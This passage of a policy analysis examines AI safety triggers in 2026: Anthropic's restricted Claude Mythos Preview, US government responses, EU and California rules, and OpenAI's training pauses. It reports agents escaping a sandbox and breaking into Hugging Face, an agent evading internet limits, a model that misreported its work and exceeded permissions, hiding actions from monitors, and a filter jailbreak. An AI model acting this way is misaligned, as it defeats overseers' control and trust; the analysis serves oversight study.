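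The critics have had more effect on Anthropic's political advocacy, or at least it has moved in the direction they wanted. Karnofsky wrote that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". Williams and Freund answered that if only regulation could solve the problem, Anthropic ought to push harder for it, and Mowshowitz complained that the company's leaders rarely said aloud how bad the situation was. Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown in September 2026 and then proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The claim that competition left Anthropic no choice would have been easier to accept if he had done so in February.

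Williams and Freund welcome the Risk Reports, especially for covering internal models, but point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Chris Painter of METR worried that without a clear threshold, danger could build up gradually and never set off an alarm. METR's 11 weeks inside the company were an improvement on self-assessment, even with the redactions. Version 3.4 requires an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report, although the Trust can also ask for one. Williams and Freund suggest some inexpensive additions, such as minimum staffing for safety goals and Board approval before the release of any model above a set level of capability. The approval requirement would give the Board a say even when executives had decided they did not need the argument from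 marginal risk.

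## Claude Mythos Preview and the government responses of 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model so good at hacking that the company would not put it on general sale. The case is a good test of external triggers because, for every other developer, this jump in the abilities of the best models happened at another company.

### What the tests found

An attacker must find a weakness in software and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the weakness. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, assesses the two skills separately.

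To measure exploit capability, Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The trend predicted a model this good around November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later in April, was about three months ahead.

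The evidence on finding weaknesses is less clear. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million of usage at the time, so its partners were also searching much harder. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, tried the model, it found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding weaknesses. It thought Mythos Preview was better mostly because it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which weaknesses mattered.

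The British government's AI Security Institute reported a large improvement in the ability to carry out complete cyberattacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the hardest exercise the model completed, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished it. The network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the Institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected target.

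These results show that a good external trigger for this event would have been hard to write. Suppose Larch had promised to retest its models and strengthen its filters whenever an outside model came out at least six months ahead of the trend. On 7 April, its only evidence of the jump would have been Anthropic's own claims. Epoch published its estimate nine weeks later, on 11 June, and the interval extended from well below six months to above it. Some benchmark results in the meantime came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, so Larch might have concluded that nothing unusual had happened. Larch could have acted on Anthropic's announcement alone, but then competitors' marketing claims could set off the trigger.

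### How Anthropic restricted access

Claude Mythos Preview showed signs of strong abilities before Anthropic had finished training it. Anthropic therefore held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before staff could use it widely, its first such review. Internal use began on 24 February, the day Anthropic replaced its scaling policy.

Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave access only to organisations that would use the model for defence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

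No trigger required Anthropic to withhold the model from general release. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the model's system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". None of the four thresholds in its new policy covers cyberattacks, and Anthropic assessed catastrophic risks under that policy as still low. The decision was a matter of judgement, based on what Anthropic had learned about its own model. A reader of the policy could not have predicted it, and Anthropic would not have broken any promise by releasing the model to everyone.

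The restriction also lacked an exit condition. Anthropic wanted to offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs, but it did not say how well those safeguards had to work. On 9 June, two months after the announcement, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which went only to trusted partners, but has much stronger filters.

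### What other developers did

Other developers took several steps in the following weeks that look like responses to Mythos Preview. The documented reasons for them are mostly different.

| Step | Documented reason or background | Link to Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI widens vetted access to its cybersecurity models (14 April) | Its own more capable models were coming, and the programme had started in February | Inferred from timing |
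| OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 (late April) and starts rolling out GPT-5.5-Cyber (7 May) | Helping defenders | Inferred from timing |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agree to government testing before release (May) | A pledge that the Trump administration had made the previous July | Press reports mention it as context |
| Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA use Mythos Preview to secure their own systems | They were Glasswing partners | Direct |

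OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published a week after Anthropic's announcement, announced that the company was extending its programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, and introduced a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests. The programmer Willison (2026), in a piece of the same title, called that model OpenAI's apparent answer to Mythos, but noted that the programme was already two months old. By the time of OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company had also released a stronger general model. If Mythos Preview influenced OpenAI at all, it probably led the company to get such tools to defenders faster rather than to pause. That may have been sensible, since most defenders could not use Anthropic's model.

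The testing agreements are with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main AI testing body. Similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had been in place since 2024. According to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*, governments, banks and utilities had spent the previous month worrying about Mythos. That worry may explain the timing of the new agreements, but they were planned before it began.

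No rival seems to have said publicly that it retested a model, added safeguards or delayed a release because of Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) offers some indirect support. It describes OpenAI's slowdown in August as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns, which would make little sense if a rival had openly done so in April. Companies may have run extra tests without announcing them.

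The best-known rules about rivals did not require a response to a rival's more capable model either. OpenAI's adjustment clause and Google's similar provisions deal only with accepting weaker safeguards, and Anthropic's promise of general upleveling applies only when a rival has better safeguards. OpenAI could not easily have used Mythos Preview to justify weaker safeguards, because Anthropic had restricted the model so tightly. If Anthropic had sold it without filters to anyone who wanted it, the clause might have allowed OpenAI to relax its own protections against hacking just as the danger rose.

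### Executive Order 14409

The US government reacted more visibly than the companies did. Anthropic dates its work with officials on a new approach to about two weeks after the Glasswing announcement, and President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a trigger with most of the parts that Larch's rule has:

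- The signal is a classified benchmarking process that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities.
- The threshold is the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Officials had 60 days to set it.
- The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic intelligence, decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.
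- The response is that the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days. The two sides also choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early.

The 30-day period comes before release to those partners, and therefore before any public release. If the scheme had existed in March, the government could have examined Mythos Preview before Apple or Microsoft received it.

Developers take part voluntarily under the order, which expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. A developer whose model the NSA designates can decline to hand it over, and the government can't use the order to stop the release, so the designation is not, strictly speaking, a trigger. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out, if the criteria for covered models are too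 narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

The arrangement also doesn't fit neatly under either own-model or external triggers, because the finding is about the developer's own model but someone outside the company makes it.

### The Commerce Department's letter

Ten days after the order, the government imposed a mandatory requirement. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own employees, access to its Mythos or Fable models, wherever that person was. Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in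 real time, it switched both models off for everyone.

This did not contradict the order, because its ban on licensing limits only what officials may do under the order itself. The department relied on export-control law. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this application of the law unprecedented because the controls applied even to using a model.

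The letter did not give details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and that in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit.

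This argument from marginal risk is fairly good here, because Anthropic tested the substitutes directly. But it leaves out that officials could reasonably have worried less about the particular bugs than about someone finding a hole in the filters around a model with Mythos-level abilities, since a wider hole might follow. Anthropic answered that thousands of hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak, and that no developer can prevent every narrow one. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, nobody could release a new frontier model.

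The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also caused more refusals of harmless coding requests. According to a letter from the Commerce Secretary that Reuters saw and DW reported, Anthropic had also agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic separately promised the government early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. The promise was not wholly new, since Anthropic had cooperated on testing for nearly two years, but the company had just lost its best product for over two weeks and was not in a strong position to refuse a voluntary scheme.

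The letter was a fast and binding trigger, but it was almost impossible to predict. Anthropic learned where the threshold was, if there was one, only after crossing it, and had to negotiate to find out what would end the suspension. Other companies learned even less because the government had not published the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) pointed out.

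On 22 June, while Anthropic's models were still under export controls, OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that the update scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, and asked what had really prompted the action against Anthropic. The scores are weak evidence of which model is more capable, because Epoch suspects that the best models have reached the test's practical ceiling. The government also seems to have been concerned about a bypass of Fable 5's filters, regardless of the model's score. But officials did not explain why they treated the two companies differently, so a developer could only guess from these cases what would trigger government action.

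### What a secret threshold does to predictability

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but did not disclose its contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) explains that the order classifies the benchmarking and the threshold but not the framework, and quotes an official saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

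Keeping the tests secret is defensible for two reasons. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that detailed benchmarks for offensive hacking could help malicious groups evaluate and improve their own systems. Secret tests are also harder to cheat on. If Larch knew the questions, it could train its model to do badly on them while leaving the model's other hacking skills intact.

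A secret threshold makes releases harder to plan. If a public rule covered any model that scored above 60 on a known test, and Larch's model scored 52 in March, Larch could book its advertising for May and guess that next year's model would need a review. With a secret threshold, Larch has to ask the NSA whether its model is covered. If the NSA says only that it isn't, Larch still doesn't know whether the model fell short by one point or by thirty, so it has to leave a month free before the next release as well.

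Keeping the framework private does less harm to companies that officials already talk to. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all commented on a draft. But Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that much of the industry did not know which models were covered, what the thresholds were, or who the trusted partners would be. Customers and researchers can't check whether officials apply the same standard to everyone.

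Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* offers a partial defence. It argues that the government has no finished method to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the scheme is mainly meant to give officials time to prepare for what is coming. This may well be true, but it should worry developers more than a secret rule would, because officials could at least apply a secret rule consistently, and without a settled method they are using their discretion.

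The policy consultant De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing such models before release is reasonable and suggests publishing the thresholds while keeping the tests classified. Export rules have long worked this way, stating the encryption key length or processor performance that required a licence while the government's assessment methods stayed secret. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a manufacturer can read the key length off its own product, while an AI developer can't work out its score on a test it has never seen. De Mooy also suggests a way around this problem, which is for the government to publish a rough screen, based on computing power or general capability, so that companies know whether they need to ask. The screen would catch some harmless models, but a company whose model fell below it could go ahead with confidence.

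Secrecy also limits which external triggers a developer can use. A finding by the NSA that Alder's model had crossed a dangerous level would be an excellent signal for Larch, since it would come from a capable tester with no product to sell. But under the order, officials share assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Larch can't write a rule that depends on the finding unless officials choose to share it.

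Washington was relying more openly on the companies' own checks by the end of September, when six of them signed a one-page accord promising safety policies and audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this approach with the June order, which the law firm thinks was a reaction to the cybersecurity risks of frontier models.

### Published rules in Europe and California

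The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, and California's Senate Bill 53, signed that September, are public. They differ from the American federal measures in what triggers them and in how much a developer can know beforehand.

| Rule | What sets it off | Is the standard public? | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA Director designates the developer's model | No | Nothing, since access is voluntary |
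| Commerce Department letter | The department decides that exports of a model need a licence | No | Get a licence before giving foreigners access |
| EU code of practice | The developer has reasonable grounds to doubt its framework, or 12 months pass | Yes, but in general terms | Reassess the framework and update it as appropriate |
| California's SB 53 | The developer materially changes its framework | Yes | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days |

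The EU code uses the word "trigger" more narrowly. Signatories must define trigger points at which they run quick tests of a model throughout its life, and must justify the choice in their frameworks. The code's examples are elapsed time, training compute, stages of development, and changes in who can use the model or what tools it has, all of which concern the developer's own model. A company could add a rival's release to its list, but the code does not require this.

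Under the code, an outside event can require a developer to reassess its framework. One of the code's examples of reasonable grounds for doing so is a serious incident or near miss involving the developer's own models "or similar models", if it probably means that the risk from one of the developer's models is unacceptable. Suppose an attacker uses Alder's model to shut down a hospital network, and Larch sells a model with much the same abilities and filters. If Larch has signed the code, it has to reassess its framework without waiting for its annual review, and may have to revise it. This is an external trigger, but a mild one, because the incident does not by itself oblige Larch to withdraw the model or stop training.

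Whether Mythos Preview triggered this duty is a matter of interpretation. The announcement on 7 April does not fit that example, because a rival's new ability is not an incident. It fits better with another of the code's examples, in which a developer's safety or security measures are likely to become materially less effective. Anthropic had just announced that its model could find serious flaws in every major operating system and browser, and other developers protect their model weights with the same software. A careful signatory could have decided to reassess its security, while a less careful one could have answered that only vetted defenders had the model and that they were already fixing the flaws. Under the code, each company makes that judgement in the first instance, and the code binds only signatories, which Meta declined to become.

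SB 53 creates no comparable duty. Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and describe in them any criteria that trigger an update, but each company chooses its own criteria. Companies must also report critical safety incidents involving their own models to the state, normally within 15 days. Those reports are confidential, and the state publishes anonymous summaries once a year, which would be of little use to a rival that wanted to react quickly.

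The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose AI model that these companies build. Larch can therefore disregard a recipe that is in a public library, but it can't disregard one merely because Alder's chatbot also provides it.

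## OpenAI's pauses of August and September 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI stopped or held back work on its most capable models several times, always because of something it had learned about its own systems. It acted once on a finding about what a model could do and twice after security incidents, and it cancelled a launch because the model had failed its safety tests. OpenAI had published rules in advance for only some of these actions.

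| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI stops some research work and later pauses part of its training for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out that its model Astra is Critical for cybersecurity |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses the two-week pause and says its largest planned training run is still on hold |
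| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI classifies Astra as Critical and judges its safeguards good enough for release |
| 20 September | An agent in training gets round its internet restrictions. OpenAI stops that run, then all training of its most capable models |
| 28 September | OpenAI cancels the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |

### The finding about Astra

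Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them, at every level of severity and without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra, which was still in development. It cited expert opinion and several days of internal tests but gave no scores.

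The scores came in on 1 September, and OpenAI decided that day that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the engine that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both.

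These results show great skill, but the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI's published examples cover only a few. OpenAI had to judge whether Astra could do the same elsewhere, and it judged cautiously. Anthropic had been similarly cautious with Claude Opus 4, but its policy required that. OpenAI's framework has no such rule. Its closest provisions call for extra safeguards on models that OpenAI *forecasts* will become Critical, and commit OpenAI to starting work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold.

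OpenAI responded by stopping internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. It extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, and said it would have government agencies and safety organisations test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

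OpenAI's framework could have required a broader pause than the one in August 2026, when OpenAI stopped only the work that fell short of its new requirements and some of Astra's training and testing continued. OpenAI had written that once a model was Critical for cybersecurity, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. In 2025 it had not yet written that standard.

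OpenAI could defend this in two ways. First, until 1 September it had decided only that Astra might be Critical, and the framework does not require a halt on that basis. Second, by the time it made the formal decision, it had drawn up stronger security requirements, which it could call its Critical standard. The second defence is hard to check, because OpenAI described those requirements in blog posts and had not added them to the framework by early December. A reader of the framework in July could have predicted that a Critical finding would slow Astra down, but not which work would stop or what would allow it to resume.

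Most of the Astra work had a fairly clear exit condition, since each job could resume once it met the new security requirements. OpenAI set a vaguer condition for the largest planned training run. It would first use smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, check the safeguards and gather "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the model behaves as its developers intend. It did not say how much evidence would be enough. Ten days later it restarted the run, saying that the new safety and security requirements were in place.

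OpenAI gave more detail to support the release of Astra. In a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on separate classifiers and restricted access to stop the requests Astra did not refuse. The large run was meant to produce future versions of Astra, for which OpenAI published no comparable results.

The framework leaves such decisions to OpenAI's leadership, but OpenAI did not disclose in August who had decided to slow Astra down.

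An external trigger might have started some of this work earlier. The abilities Anthropic announced for Claude Mythos Preview in April came close to OpenAI's definition of Critical. A rule that treated such an announcement as a warning would have given OpenAI four months to build isolated training environments before it needed them for Astra. OpenAI's framework has no such rule, and its only clause about a rival's dangerous model deals with lowering safeguards.

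### The July break-in

In July, OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a controlled environment during a cybersecurity test. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and of four other services that OpenAI did not name. They also compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. La Opinión's *OpenAI frena el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (2026) reports that OpenAI later described this as the most serious activity of its kind it had found until then.

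OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided case by case which jobs could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks, often with access to tools, and receives rewards for doing them well.

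OpenAI's explanations of the two-week pause differ slightly. On 18 August it gave both the break-in and the finding about Astra as reasons for slowing down. On 1 September it wrote that the two weeks had followed the break-in and that it had used them to harden its training infrastructure. The later account is more convincing, because the break-in had exposed weak infrastructure and OpenAI responded separately to the finding about Astra. If the later account is right, the break-in caused the longest general stop of the summer, although the framework had no stopping rule for such an event.

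OpenAI had anticipated the danger in its framework, warning beside the High threshold for cybersecurity that a model able to get past sandboxes (isolated environments for running code) and monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. But if OpenAI found evidence that its safeguards were not working, it had promised only to validate the information and review whether the safeguards were sufficient, and it improvised the rest of its response.

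A capability threshold would not have caught the July incident. Astra took no part in it, and OpenAI had not classified any other model as Critical. The framework's thresholds measure what a model can do, but the break-in also depended on what the agents were inclined to do. OpenAI later tested this inclination by giving models very hard hacking tasks alongside a tempting target that they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the target in 56% of tests, while the more capable Astra never did.

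That result may make Astra look safer than it is, because OpenAI wrote the test after the break-in and had been training Astra to respect this kind of limit. Still, a company that tracked only capability scores would have considered Astra the more dangerous model, even though the model with the lower scores was more likely to attack something it shouldn't. Larch's virology test also measures only capability. A score of 30 shows how much virology the model knows, but not whether it would break out of its isolated network to look up the other answers.

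### The 30-minute rule

On 18 August OpenAI announced a trigger designed for incidents. Automated monitors check the model's internal activity, reasoning and actions, and pass anything worrying to more powerful systems for investigation. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

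Unlike most triggers in published frameworks, this one has a deadline and names the people who must act. It also puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, so a team that is still arguing after half an hour has to stop. The rule covers all reinforcement learning, and all evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covers any use with tools. The rule includes no stated condition for ending the pause.

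Such a rule will cause some unnecessary stops. Suppose Larch gets 50 top-priority alerts a year, 45 of them false, and its staff can clear two thirds of the false ones in half an hour. Larch will then stop work 15 times a year because of false alerts. That is tolerable if each stop lasts an afternoon, but much less tolerable if each lasts 11 days.

### The September halt

The new system faced a serious test on 20 September. An agent in a training run was supposed to use a stored copy of the web to find information about a person. When its searches failed, it bypassed its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot, although nobody had asked it to test the restrictions.

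The monitoring system detected the activity about 15 minutes after the agent first got outside, and a reviewer acknowledged the alert three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that this led to confusion about whether anyone was supposed to stop it. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

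The 30-minute rule seems to have been written for violations like unauthorised internet access. If the rule applied, staff should have stopped the run within about 48 minutes of the agent getting out, even if the 30 minutes are counted from the reviewer's acknowledgement. They stopped it after about 168 minutes. The rule was a month old, and its deadline was of little use when staff were unsure whether they or the software had to act.

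OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research job's further output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. That fixes the delay in carrying out an order, but in September much of the delay came before anyone gave one.

OpenAI went much further than the rule required. After stopping the affected run, it paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. ChatGPT stayed available. OpenAI abandoned the model involved and said it would start a new run with better alignment training, even though the reward system had already penalised the behaviour correctly. La Opinión notes that OpenAI considered the incident less serious than earlier ones. The company was alarmed because the incident had exposed a weakness in the protections it had strengthened after July.

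OpenAI explained the decision by referring to its safety case for the training, which assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that the monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded. The assumption about the monitors held, but the model could reach the internet, and other training runs might have depended on the same restrictions.

A safety case can therefore work as a set of triggers. Staff can monitor each assumption, and if one turns out to be false, the company no longer has a reason to believe that the run is safe. For people who have read the safety case, this is more predictable than deciding after each incident how worried to be. Outsiders would also need to see the assumptions to predict how the company will respond.

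On 28 September, during the halt, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, an "aspirational north star". Its guidelines recommend a monitoring system that can pause a run automatically before it does harm, and tamper-proof records of what agents do. They also recommend tracking how often a model recognises that it is being tested, with a limit beyond which work stops. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company.

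This fills a gap in the 2025 framework, which OpenAI organised mainly around release decisions. The framework requires a standard set of tests before deployment, but testing during development depends on a forecast that the model could pose a severe risk at that stage. The July and September incidents both happened before any release decision. By November, OpenAI required one safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and another before public release.

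### The evidence for resuming

OpenAI set two conditions for ending the September halt: confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming of the system. It resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the company's own count of 11 days, which starts on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the first run. OpenAI decided on the wider halt later, so that halt may have been somewhat shorter.

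For the red-teaming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents succeeded in several ways, partly by finding flaws in widely used software, which nobody had known were dangerous. OpenAI fixed the problems, tightened its network restrictions and informed the software's maintainers. It concluded that the tests had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without the monitors noticing.

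That is a limited assurance, because it allows for a route that is difficult to use or one that the monitors would detect. In September, staff took hours to act on what the monitors had detected. The exit condition was also weak, because it committed OpenAI to more red-teaming but didn't require the red team to fail. Larch's rule, by contrast, ends a hold only if the outside team fails. The holes OpenAI's test found are a good reason to run such tests, but repairing them doesn't show that none are left.

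The August restart is another reason for doubt. OpenAI restarted its large run on 28 August because its new requirements were in place, but 23 days later an agent got through the network restrictions in one of the company's training runs. OpenAI had accepted inadequate evidence in August, at least about the network.

Outsiders had not confirmed the repairs either. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several new weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

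### The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra

While the September halt was still in force, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model wrote better than the existing GPT-6 Astra, handled complex jobs on its own and was less inclined to cut corners, but it was also more deceptive. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, recounts from a Wall Street Journal report that in some tests the model did not accurately report what it had done, and that it tended to exceed its permissions without checking first. It also sometimes used outside tools and services when that could be risky.

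Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She described a trade-off, which NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) explains as a balance between persistence and unauthorised behaviour. A model that keeps trying when a task gets hard is more useful but also more likely to try something it shouldn't. The agent that reached the chatbot in September had been persistent in this way. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that OpenAI nevertheless treats the two cases as separate.

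The framework partly covers this case. OpenAI must assess the danger from misalignment whenever a model is High or Critical in any of the framework's fields. It can argue that such a model is safe because the model has shown very few signs of deception or because it reliably follows instructions. GPT-6.1 Astra would have done badly on both, but the framework also allows arguments from good monitoring or restricted access, so a poor result on honesty does not by itself block a release. The framework also sets no maximum rate of deception.

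Nobody outside OpenAI could therefore have predicted the result from the test scores, even if OpenAI had published them. News reports compare the model with its predecessor, which was less deceptive. If OpenAI requires each new model to be no more deceptive than the last, the standard changes with every release, and an unusually honest model would make the next one harder to release. If OpenAI instead uses a fixed rate of deception as its standard, it could publish that rate.

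NPR reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. OpenAI set no exit condition because it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra instead of holding it until it passed. It planned to find the root cause, reuse the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and reward the right behaviour in reinforcement learning, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. OpenAI therefore lost one round of later-stage training and some time, but not its much larger investment in the base model.

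### What the stops cost OpenAI

OpenAI says the stops were expensive, and in August it wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If Larch spent $50 million on running models during a training project, monitoring them would cost about another $10 million. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost of monitoring directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

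In November OpenAI said that pausing had hurt its competitive position. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company used the pause as an example when it argued for shared limits. The pause plausibly set OpenAI back somewhat, since rivals did not have to stop when it did. But OpenAI has not said by how much, and some smaller training runs and evaluations continued in August.

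Critics doubt that the pauses show much restraint. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, asked whether OpenAI had caught the danger in time, because its agents had escaped from test environments at least three times in the three weeks before the August announcement. OpenAI did act before releasing Astra, but the framework calls for safeguards on Critical models during development. Astra already existed when OpenAI began moving its work into safer environments, so the trigger came late for a danger that starts in training.

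Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, and said Altman could join the request if he had meant what he said about slowing down. California sued the company in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

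The pauses don't refute that charge, since a company can rush its work and still stop when something goes badly wrong. They show that OpenAI will accept some delay without a law requiring it or a rival promising to pause too. The September halt is better evidence of this than the cancelled launch. OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold GPT-6.1 Astra back, because customers would soon have noticed a coding assistant that lied about its work. In September it stopped its most important research because an agent in a training run had asked a chatbot some questions, which customers would not have noticed. By then, however, OpenAI was under heavy public and political scrutiny, and a second break-in like July's could have been ruinous.

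None of these pauses showed whether OpenAI would accept a long one. The general halts lasted two weeks and 11 days, and OpenAI itself decided when to end each one. The next such decision may be easier to check because, under agreements OpenAI announced in November, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI held back this kind of work in August and restarted it based on its own evidence.

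## Anthropic's delay of November 2026 and its proposed waiting periods

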